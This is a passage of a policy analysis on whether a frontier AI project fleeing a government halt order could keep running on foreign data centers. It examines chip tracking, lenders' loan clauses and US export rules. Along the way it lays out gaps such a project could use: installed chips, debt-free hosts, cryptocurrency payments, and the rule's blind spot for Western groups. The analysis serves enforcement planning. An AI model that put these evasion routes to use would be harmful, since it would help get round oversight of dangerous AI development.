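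Nvidia has been more willing to track chips than to disable them. It announced its monitoring software in December 2025 and described it as optional. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to use the software to become official partners, Tom's Hardware reports. On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. This requirement appears in an official press release, unlike the four customer rules.

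The requirement may take a long time to reach most hosts. The software covered just over 100,000 data center GPUs at the time of the announcement, which is at most a percent or two of the world's AI computing power. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but has not said what will happen to a host that refuses to cooperate. Presumably the host would lose access to new chips, so the requirement has the same limits as Nvidia's other rules.

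The software estimates a chip's location partly from how long data takes to travel across the network. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of it. This could reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not that a fleeing project was renting it in Malaysia, because the chip would still be where its owner had said.

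Other data from the same software might reveal more. It records how heavily each GPU is working and how fast data moves between servers, Jacobs reports, so thousands of chips running together at full load for months would stand out. But permitted training runs look much the same, so an investigator would still need the customer's name to know whether a run was forbidden. The host also installs and manages the software itself.

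Congress may soon require location checks by law on advanced chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would order the Commerce Department to impose them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act in March 2026. Eastland reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law at that point, and Congress could still change it.

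The bill is aimed mainly at chips not yet shipped. Its 2025 text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, requires a location check before a chip is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". A host that keeps the chips it already has would apparently not have to do anything. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would accept site inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip, and it would not let anyone disable a diverted chip.

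Nvidia's public and private positions on tracking seem to differ. A trade association that includes Nvidia opposed the bill in March as untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Foster plans a tougher bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. A government could then stop a host by letting its licences lapse, without entering the building. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his party won control of both chambers of Congress in November. The bill therefore has a better chance than it had before. Even so, millions of existing chips have no such mechanism. A fleeing project could use those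 for years, and they would probably become more valuable.

### Other sources of chips

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, might sell to a host that Nvidia had refused for commercial reasons. It would have little reason to sell to one that the US government had identified as a problem, and US export controls cover its chips too. A developer switching to AMD chips would also need to adapt its training software, which could take weeks or months.

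Huawei is outside Washington's direct control but has few chips to spare. Tom's Hardware reports that it expects to make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026. China's supply from all sources could reach 3.5 million, while demand there is well above 5 million. Huawei would probably also need at least Beijing's tacit approval to supply a foreign project under a halt order while China was short of chips, and a project with that approval would have a government's support.

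Second-hand chips are a more realistic source. The thousands of B300s on sale since November could replace a medium-sized host's losses for years, if their owners will sell to it. Tom's Hardware puts the international price of a B300 system at about $600,000, compared with $2.8 million on the Chinese black market in October. At eight chips per system, replacing 9% of a 4,000-chip cluster each year would cost about $27 million on the open market or about $127 million on the black market. A rich backer could pay either amount, and the host wouldn't need to replace any chips during a short project.

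The black-market price also shows that a ban makes chips more expensive without ending the supply. But that is the price in China, where demand is enormous and smugglers have established routes. A host elsewhere might pay less, or might struggle to find a seller. If the Chip Security Act keeps its wording on transfers within a country, resellers who want to obey US law will also have to provide location checks on the chips they sell.

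A project that only needed to run a finished model might manage with ordinary retail hardware. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 because they were short of better chips. The cards are mostly useful for simpler tasks, such as processing a user's question before the model answers it, and are poorly suited to large-scale training. But they are so widely available that Nvidia could hardly keep them from a small project.

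### What the three views gain

Companies that want a future as AI clouds depend on their chip vendors. Nvidia and its distributors reportedly imposed several new conditions within five months, and many companies began adjusting almost immediately. If the US government supported a halt order, that pressure should keep nearly all the large neoclouds from hosting projects that flee the order.

The case that these hosts could shelter a fleeing project is stronger for the chips they already have. Nothing in the public record suggests that Nvidia could stop an installed cluster within months, and even on a pessimistic estimate of wear, most of a cluster would still work after a year. The project would still need a host willing to give up future chip supply, and the evidence shows only why such a host might exist.

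The limits on what Nvidia can do at a host's site support the consent view. When Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list, as Huang told the Senate. Nvidia could not force its way in, whereas local police could have entered and disconnected the servers the same day. Location software may make such police action easier by showing a government which building to ask another government to search.

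Megaspeed could now provide the clearest test. If its blacklisted Malaysian subsidiary still has most of its chips in use at the end of 2027, without new supplies or official support, a vendor's refusal to deal with a host is too slow to stop a project lasting months. If the machines are idle by then, that would support the dependence view's claim about vendors if the hardware had broken, but not if a landlord had ended the lease.

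## What lenders, backers and anchor tenants can stop

A host that no longer needs anything from Nvidia may still owe money on its chips. CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific together had about $61 billion in loans by September 2026, four times as much as a year before, according to The Economist, cited in Dagens PS's *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade*. Lenders can refuse such companies new money within days. It is harder for them to stop a host that already has its chips, because they need grounds to act under the loan and must then take control of something the host needs to operate.

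### How a host borrows to buy GPUs

CoreWeave's loans are the best documented, because its shares trade in New York and it has to publish its important contracts. A $3.1 billion loan that it took out in May 2026 works roughly like this:

1. CoreWeave signs contracts to supply computing power to certain customers, then transfers those contracts to a subsidiary.
2. The subsidiary borrows in stages as it buys GPU servers for those customers. Bankers call this a delayed-draw term loan.
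3. The customers pay their rent into bank accounts over which the lenders have rights of control.
4. The subsidiary repays the loan every month out of the rent, and its parent company gets what is left.
5. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can demand the whole debt at once and take the chips, the accounts and the subsidiary itself.

CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the main terms. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, and the debt is due in November 2031. The parent guarantees all of it. Once the borrowing phase ends, the subsidiary's income must be at least 1.35 times its debt payments. Defaults include a missed payment, a broken promise, a change of owner, a default on certain other debts, and certain "adverse events" that affect the main contracts.

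Loan terms depend heavily on who the customer is. CoreWeave pays only 2.25 points above SOFR on an $8.5 billion loan from March, and the parent company guarantees the debt only if it commits specified "bad acts", according to CoreWeave's March *Form 8-K* (2026). *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares seven of the company's loan agreements, reports that Meta's contracts secure that loan. It also reports that CoreWeave pays 13 points above SOFR on loans for customers without a good credit rating, and that these loans cover only 60% of the cost of the equipment, compared with 90% for the best customers. A bank seems very unlikely to lend against a contract with a fleeing project on any terms, so a host that wanted to buy chips for one would need cash.

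### Clauses that would catch a fleeing project

The May loan depends on particular customers, whose names CoreWeave redacts in the published text. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) has a "cash trap" that applies if a breach of either of two customer contracts is serious enough to let one side end it. In loans of this kind, a cash trap holds back money that would otherwise go to the parent. A subsidiary that gave those customers' chips to a fleeing project would almost certainly commit such a breach.

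Lenders may also restrict who rents the chips once the first contracts end. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan in August lasts about five years, but the first contracts for the chips average about three, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). After those contracts end, CoreWeave may rent the chips to other customers only if it meets conditions in the loan agreement.

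Secured loans also commonly forbid a borrower to ship the chips elsewhere, and lenders have good reason to insist on this. In the May loan, the lenders register their claims under US and Canadian law, and claims registered only in those two countries may be worth little in a third.

Lenders have recently tightened the clauses that require borrowers to obey the law. Loans of this size normally include promises to comply with sanctions. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan proposed more specific wording in November 2026 for a loan to Bridge Data Centres, formerly Megaspeed's landlord. The wording covers US export controls and the Entity List, and a breach could let the banks declare a default. A proposed $300 million loan to GMI Cloud, for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use, has stricter terms. GMI would have to repay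 everything early if the US government added Tencent to a list of restricted parties, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*.

A halt order alone might not trigger any of this, because a host abroad that takes the developer's money may be breaking neither sanctions nor export rules. But if the US government blacklisted the developer, a clause like GMI's would take effect that day, and the bank would not have to prove anything about what the chips were computing. How much lenders can do therefore depends largely on how soon a government blacklists the developer.

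After a default, the lenders can "accelerate" the loan, which makes the whole balance due immediately. Under the May agreement, they can also charge a premium if this happens in the first three years. In the first year, the premium is a "make-whole" amount, which roughly replaces the interest the lenders would lose. It is 2% of the debt in the second year and 1% in the third.

### How banks reacted in November 2026

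The new US rule on chips and remote access, which came out on November 16, gave banks a reason to act on their caution. Work on a $480 million loan to Aolani, for chips that ByteDance would use, stopped almost at once. Bankers at five lenders talked about pulling out or not joining, and some privately called the loan dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. By the end of the month, one bank had turned down a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba, and others were hesitating over a loan to Bridge of up to $6.6 billion (NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*). In early December, The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reported that lenders increasingly wanted proof of a US export licence before releasing money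 for chips.

Banks outside the United States also reacted, but more slowly. Dina reports that in mid-November about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their terms had not changed and that American banks ran the greater risk. Within two weeks, Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks were reviewing their data center clients. They were still far quicker than Washington, which took at least 22 months to blacklist Megaspeed.

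But nearly all of this concerned money that the hosts had not yet received. It is much less clear what lenders can do about money they have already lent. The Business Times describes a $255 million loan to PaleBlueDot AI, a US neocloud, for chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu will use. One of the lenders was asking lawyers whether a change in the law could force early repayment, which suggests that it had no obvious right to demand its money back.

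Lenders may also influence a host without invoking any clause. In a February memo, for example, Bridge told its lenders that Zenlayer had taken over Megaspeed's space. The memo doesn't prove that the lenders asked for the change, but Bridge evidently thought they would want to know.

### What lenders can seize abroad

If a host defaults and its chips are in a country whose courts won't help, the lenders would start with the bank accounts. Under CoreWeave's May agreement, they have control agreements over every account of the borrower, so they could block its cash without needing access to a data center. They also hold a pledge over all the shares in the subsidiary. If they take those shares, they can appoint new managers, who can tell the staff to end the project's access and the landlord to cut the power. The lenders can also claim the money from the parent under its guarantee.

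The chips are the hardest thing for lenders to take. If the staff on site ignored the new managers, the lenders would need help from a local judge, the police or a cooperative landlord. They would then have to remove several hundred heavy servers and find a buyer, and US export rules may limit who can buy them. Used chips also lose value during a legal dispute.

Lenders can reach a host with an American parent and American bank accounts even if they can't reach its chips. A host whose company, accounts and guarantor are all in a country that won't help foreign lenders could defy them for a long time, but it probably has little foreign debt because few foreign banks would have lent to it.

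A bank also cares more about getting its money back than about enforcing a halt order. If the project pays on time and the bank can legally accept the money, the bank might do best to wait. It would act sooner if it feared prosecution or losing its business in the United States.

### Backers and anchor tenants

Many converted miners could not have borrowed much on their own credit. TeraWulf's tenant, for example, is Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company that lenders would not readily trust to pay rent for many years. Google provided a backstop, a promise to pay the rent if Fluidstack doesn't, so lenders could treat the rent almost as if Google owed it. *Bitcoin Mining's AI Pivot* (insights4vc, 2026) reports that such guarantees have let miners borrow up to 85% of a project's cost.

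Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has agreed that until April 2032 it will buy any computing power CoreWeave can't sell, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*.

| Host | Backer or anchor tenant | Support |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Google | $3.2 billion of guarantees, and 14% of the shares |
| Cipher | Google | Support for Fluidstack's lease at Barber Lake |
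| IREN | Microsoft | $1.9 billion paid in advance |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia | $2 billion of shares bought in January 2026, and the promise to buy unsold capacity |

These backers can refuse to support a host's next building, but they can't switch off its machines. Nvidia could be especially hard to replace, because it is becoming a guarantor for other data centers as well. In August it agreed to guarantee part of the value of nine buildings that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion. It had paid nothing under those guarantees by mid-November, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026). A host that offended Nvidia could therefore lose both a guarantor and its place in the queue for chips. Nvidia may become more selective anyway. *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's then interim chief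 promised in November to take a "very strong look" at future financing.

An anchor tenant, the large customer whose long contract makes the loan possible, matters even more. A fleeing project that rented 4,000 H100s for six months at double the market rate, as in the earlier example, would pay about $98 million, or 1% of IREN's $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. Assuming the same profit margin on both contracts, IREN should turn the project down if it sees more than about a 1% chance that accepting would lose it Microsoft. Microsoft would presumably also want back any unused part of its advance payment.

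The contract may not let Microsoft leave just because it dislikes another customer. But Microsoft could still decline to renew, and few companies would risk losing their largest customer by relying on a lawyer's reading of a termination clause.

CoreWeave has more big customers, but too few to be relaxed about losing any of them. At the end of September it had $132.5 billion in signed contracts left to fulfil, according to Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later*. Commitments of $35 billion from Meta and around $22 billion from OpenAI equal up to 43% of that total. Losing a customer also doesn't reduce CoreWeave's debt. Under one of its older loans, the repayments stay the same if a customer renegotiates or shortens its contract, unless the lenders agree to lower them.

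### Would a host in trouble be more willing?

Many neoclouds had money troubles by late 2026. None of the five companies in The Economist's figures made an operating profit. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, more than twice its adjusted operating income of $379 million, and must repay almost $11 billion of debt in 2027. In late November, the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*.

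Smaller companies are probably worse off. Nebius had just borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup, but its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said in October that some sources of credit had temporarily dried up, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened*. The research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently, which would be about 160 of the roughly 200 worldwide.

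Lenders will still lend against chips that a strong customer has rented. In the same week that CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded 18%, its banks were preparing a loan at 7% to 7.5% against chips for Meta, and already had enough investor interest to fill it. The banks later offered $4.3 billion of the loan at 3.25 points above the benchmark, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. CoreWeave also repaid more than $1 billion on its three oldest chip loans in the third quarter. Its rising prices show that it has plenty of customers, so its trouble is mostly the cost of its debt. Idle chips are more likely at the Asian hosts that are losing Chinese customers.

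An owner close to bankruptcy has a reason to take risks. The owner keeps the company if a fleeing project's fees save it, while the lenders bear most of the loss if the project brings disaster. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and it suggests that some failing hosts would accept such a project.

Lenders know this too, and watch weak borrowers more closely. A host that misses a financial test has to ask its lenders for a waiver, and they can demand a list of its customers in return. After a default, the lenders or a court-appointed manager would decide who uses the chips. So a heavily indebted host in trouble is probably a worse refuge than a healthy one, except before its lenders find out.

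A struggling host with little debt, by contrast, has empty racks and nobody who can overrule its owner. If hosts failed, a rich supporter of a fleeing project could also buy a whole company, including its chips, building and power contract. The creditors would want the best price, though banks would presumably check the buyer's identity first.

### The yearly payment on 10,000 GPUs

An eight-chip server with Nvidia's B300 costs about $600,000 at the international price given earlier, so 10,000 chips cost about $750 million. Suppose that lenders finance 70% of this, as under CoreWeave's newest loan, and that the host repays in equal yearly amounts over five years. The yearly payment is

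payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵)

where r is the interest rate. For a loan of $525 million, this gives:

| Interest rate | Comparable borrowing | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 7.25% | CoreWeave's loan against Meta's contract | $129 million |
| 10% | A host with weaker customers (assumed) | $138 million |
| 18% | CoreWeave's ordinary bonds in late November | $168 million |

At the late-November rent of $7.19 an hour, 10,000 chips in constant use would bring in about $630 million a year. Long contracts pay less: at the $3.09 an hour in Datasection's Osaka contract, which covers slightly older chips, the same number would bring in about $271 million. The host has to pay for power, space and staff out of this revenue, but if its racks are full it can service the debt at either price.

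Now suppose the racks are empty and a fleeing project rents 4,000 of the chips for six months at $7.19 per chip-hour. It would pay about $126 million, which is 91% of the yearly loan payment at 10% interest. For a host with no other customers, that might prevent a default. But if the lenders accelerated the loan early in its first year, the host would owe about $525 million at once, plus the premium, and the project's money would cover less than a quarter of it. Even if the lenders did nothing, the host would owe about $439 million after a year and would need new customers.

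CoreWeave's May agreement also lets the borrower repay early if it pays the same premium it would owe after a default. On $525 million, that premium would be $10.5 million, or 2%, in the second year. A billionaire could therefore end the lenders' control by paying off the loan and the premium.

### Hosts without lenders

A breakaway group would do better with an owner who has already paid for the chips. Such owners should become more common as companies repay their chip loans. CoreWeave still owed about $6.4 billion on its three oldest chip loans at the end of September, and at the third-quarter pace it would finish repaying them in early 2028. Other companies that bought chips in 2023 and 2024 may be at a similar stage. Those chips are mostly H100s and H200s, which would suit a fleeing project.

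Miners can raise money by selling the bitcoin they hold, which other clouds can't do. Riot paid for $96 million of land in January 2026 by selling 1,080 bitcoin. CleanSpark, another US miner, held 13,099 bitcoin early in 2026, according to insights4vc. At the end-of-June price, these would be worth about $765 million, enough to buy the 10,000 chips in the example outright. But miners are spending their coins quickly, and Bitdeer has almost none left. Those moving into AI on a large scale mostly borrow against future rent instead, with help from Google and Microsoft, according to Bitfinex's *What the AI Pivot Means for Bitcoin Miners — and Bitcoin* (2026).

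A converted miner would also know how to handle a customer who pays in cryptocurrency, because miners earn bitcoin and pay for power in ordinary money. This would help a project whose bank accounts the home state had frozen. Banks would still be involved, since somebody has to exchange the coins for the currency the host uses to pay its staff and electricity bill. The larger exchanges check their customers' identities, and anyone can read the record of bitcoin payments.

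Some funding bypasses banks without involving cryptocurrency. Compute Labs, which promotes investment in GPUs as assets that earn rent, argues in Investing News Network's *The Digital Power Plant* that small clouds are stuck between slow banks and venture investors who want too much control. Compute Labs has a product to sell. Investors who want steady rent would also worry about a fleeing project as much as a bank would. A patron who shares the project's aims would be a much better source of money. Private ownership also helps, because a private company has no public shareholders to alarm and usually publishes less.

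The evidence so far covers loans that banks refused to make. Only a default by a host with its chips in an uncooperative country would show how much lenders can do after making a loan. The key measure is the time lenders take to gain control of the machines after the default. A nine-week training run would finish if they needed six months, but probably not if they could block the host's accounts within a week and the power company then went unpaid.

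## Which home-state laws reach a host abroad

A government can block a host's bank accounts as soon as it has a legal reason, while a lender has to wait for the host to break the terms of its loan. The government needs a law that applies to the host or to someone the host depends on. The United States has more such laws than any other country, and in November 2026 it added one on renting computing power in data centers abroad. The new rule wouldn't apply to an American or European project fleeing a halt order. The US could use other powers against such a project, some within days, but using them wouldn't in itself switch off a machine in another country.

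### How a law follows people, companies and chips

A state has much more freedom to make laws about what people do abroad than to enforce them there. It can forbid its citizens to train a certain model anywhere in the world, but its police can't enter a Malaysian data center without Malaysia's permission. It has to wait for the offenders to come home, seize what they own at home, or put pressure on companies that want to do business with it.

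Nationality is the least disputed basis for applying a country's laws abroad. An American developer that opens a branch in Malaysia is still an American company. If it sets up a Malaysian subsidiary instead, most US sanctions don't bind the subsidiary directly, though they do bind the American parent and any Americans on the staff. US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provided otherwise, so the law behind a halt order would need to cover work abroad explicitly. Even then, extradition would be difficult, because most treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and a fleeing project would choose a country where it wasn't a crime.

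A state can also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. US courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on this basis since 1945, and the European Union's AI Act covers foreign providers when people in the Union use their systems' output. A government that halted a project as a danger to its population could make the same argument against the host, even if the host had no other tie to the country. But a host whose owner never travels or keeps money there might ignore the claim.

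The United States also claims authority over goods, a claim that other governments accept less readily. Its Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, still apply to an American chip when one foreign buyer resells it to another. They also cover many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because it uses American technology to make them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this control still applies to advanced chips worldwide. Such a chip remains controlled inside a foreign-built server, according to National Law Review (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that because the controls never expire, even a landlord that only houses its tenants' servers may be liable. For a host with no American owners, staff or customers, the chips may be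 the only tie to US law.

Allies have resisted this kind of claim before. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors anyway. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

### The November 2026 rule

Before November, US export rules clearly covered recipients of advanced chips, but it was much less clear whether the rules covered renters. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that sellers needed a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company's own office was elsewhere. Country Group D:5 is the US list of 22 arms-embargoed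 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data center gives or will give these same D:5 and Macau companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. The bureau decides applications case by case.

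TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s.

For newer hardware, the limit is equivalent to 334 B200s, 223 B300s, or four GB300 racks with 72 chips each (National Law Review, 2026). The limit is low. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's abandoned system of country caps, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take about two years to complete a GPT-4-sized training run. The 8,000 Blackwell chips that Moonshot reportedly discussed renting in Europe would be about 24 times the limit if they were B200s.

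Only the computing power that the restricted customers can use counts towards the limit, so a host with 50,000 chips may still rent a few hundred to a Chinese company. But the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads, even when only a digital connection joins them. A customer therefore can't avoid the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten linked sites. Several hosts that pooled their chips for one training run might count as linked during that run. Nobody has tested this, and a host that didn't know about the others might lack the knowledge the rule requires.

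The rule also covers chips a host already has. If a data center starts serving restricted customers above the limit after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license for it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American operators abroad are not exempt. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because their chips have never left the country.

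### Customer checks, deadlines and five more countries

Chip sellers must now check who a data center's customers are. To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, a seller has to obtain the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Nvidia reportedly began demanding customer lists for commercial reasons, and something close to that demand now has legal force.

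Putting a different name on the contract may not help the customer either. The rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the computing power to train a model for a Chinese company or supply one to it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Even when a sale needs no license, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use might need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The main exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops, and these must be reported to BIS.

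Hosts that were already serving restricted customers above the limit "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a license after the 90-day deadline in February. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift. The threat also mainly concerns future chip purchases, so it would worry a growing company like Aolani much more than an owner who had finished buying.

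Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller sends BIS monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless only preapproved companies are involved. These requirements would slow the growth of hosts in several of the places where private companies served Chinese developers, but they do not affect chips that stay where they are and keep the same kind of customer.

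### The gap for a Western project

The rule depends on where the customer comes from, and being American or European does not trigger it. Suppose a breakaway group of American engineers forms a company in Norway and rents 4,000 H100s there, which total about 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit. The host needs no license under section 744.24 if nobody in a restricted country owns or controls the group and the group isn't working for anyone the rule covers. Even if a seller asked the host all the right questions about Chinese ownership, the truthful answers would raise no concern.

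In Malaysia the rule could even favour the project. If the group kept an American parent company and bought its own chips, it would be exempt from the new license for that country, though BIS would learn from the monthly reports where the chips were. It would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Malaysia to get away from American courts. The rule would most clearly catch a Chinese developer fleeing an order from Beijing, though Washington probably did not write it for that purpose.

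BIS also removed a control that would have been more useful. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have brought those weights under US export rules worldwide, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. The threshold is about five times the computing used to train GPT-4 and a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so the control would have covered only the largest models. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule deleted the classification.

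Restoring 4E091 would make it an offence to move the weights without a license, and prosecutors would not need to prove what the project did afterwards. It would not make the weights much harder to move, since a developer can upload them within a day or so. A halt order could include the same ban on unlicensed transfers for the developers it named, but the export classification would also cover someone else who later took a copy abroad.

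BIS could close most of the gap by adding projects under a halt order to section 744.24. Sellers already have to check customers, and the provisions on linked sites and changes of use could stay mostly as they are. But it would still need a legal basis for regulating what a foreign company does with its own chips, and lawyers already doubt it has one for the Chinese case.

### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

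For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power. It concluded this in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any "commodity, software, or technology to the user".

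Members of Congress therefore proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The power would depend on a finding that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate version, U.S. Congress' *S. 3519* (2025), which went to the Banking Committee. The bill was still not law by mid-November 2026 and will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

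WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS then issued the rule without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

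The legal dispute is mostly about the meaning of "transfer". US export rules have long treated a change in a product's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. BIS can therefore argue that a host which starts renting to a Chinese developer has put its chips to a new end use. Without such a rule, a host could promise to serve local universities, receive the chips, and sign up Chinese customers the next day. But the chips haven't changed hands, and nobody has received anything the regulations control. If renting were a transfer, it is hard to see why BIS told companies for so long that it wasn't, or why it asked Congress for a new power.

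The objection is weaker against the part of the rule that covers shipments, because a seller that sends chips to Malaysia is exporting them, and BIS may attach conditions to an export. It is strongest against applying the rule to installed chips, which matters most for a fleeing project. A court is unlikely to rule quickly, because export law exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of its rules. A company might have to break the rule and then raise the objection in its defence.

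BIS also claims that some of the earlier rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule required a license for exports "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now reads this to include chips for a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It says companies in violation should report themselves. In its May 2026 guidance, however, BIS had said that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules did not need to stop using their chips "until further notice". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

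A host could rent to an American breakaway group today without needing a license, then find in a year that BIS had reinterpreted an old rule. A cautious company would probably refuse for that reason alone, but an owner with no plans to buy chips, travel to the United States or use American banks might not care.

### What a home state could use instead

The US government has several other ways to act against a host, and some have worked very quickly when officials were ready to use them.

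| Power | New legal step | A fast example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter requiring a supplier to get a license | None, if an existing control fits | August 2022: immediate limits on Nvidia's sales of A100 and H100 chips to China |
| Entity List | Decision by a committee of agencies, then a published notice | May 2019: Huawei's listing took effect the day after the announcement |
| Emergency sanctions | Designation, plus a new presidential order if no existing one fits | February 2025: an order against the International Criminal Court named its prosecutor from the start |
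| Limits on US persons | New rule, and perhaps a new statute | October 2022: limits on helping advanced chip factories in China applied after five days |
| License for a destination | New rule | November 2026: in force three days after BIS filed it |
| Trading halt | None for a temporary halt | February 2022: Nasdaq halted Yandex four days after Russia invaded Ukraine |

These dates leave out the preparation, which can take far longer than the final step. The November rule took three days from filing to taking effect, but BIS had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months earlier. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List at least 22 months after the investigation began. A government that had already decided to halt a project would need less preparation, because it would know whom it was looking for and wouldn't need to prove that chips had gone to China.

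BIS could add a host to the Entity List fairly easily. It can list a foreign company that it reasonably believes is acting, or is likely to act, against US national security or foreign policy, and it needs no criminal conviction. In May 2025 it warned that it could list a foreign company for training AI models for Chinese customers if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq. A host that sheltered a dangerous American project would be a natural addition. But a listing mainly stops shipments to the host, and most of an installed cluster would keep working for years without new parts. Listing the project itself might do even less, because on BIS's older view the host sends the project no goods.

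License letters are similarly limited. The November rule lets BIS tell a particular company by letter that it needs a license for specified items, but section 744.24 allows this only to address the risk that restricted customers will use those items. For a Western project, BIS would have to rely on another control, such as one on military uses, or write a new control.

Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act do more because they freeze money as well as stop goods. Dollar payments usually pass through an American bank, so the host would lose most of its ordinary international banking. The freeze would also cover any company in which the host owned at least a half share. This comes close to the quick block on accounts that lenders would struggle to get on their own.

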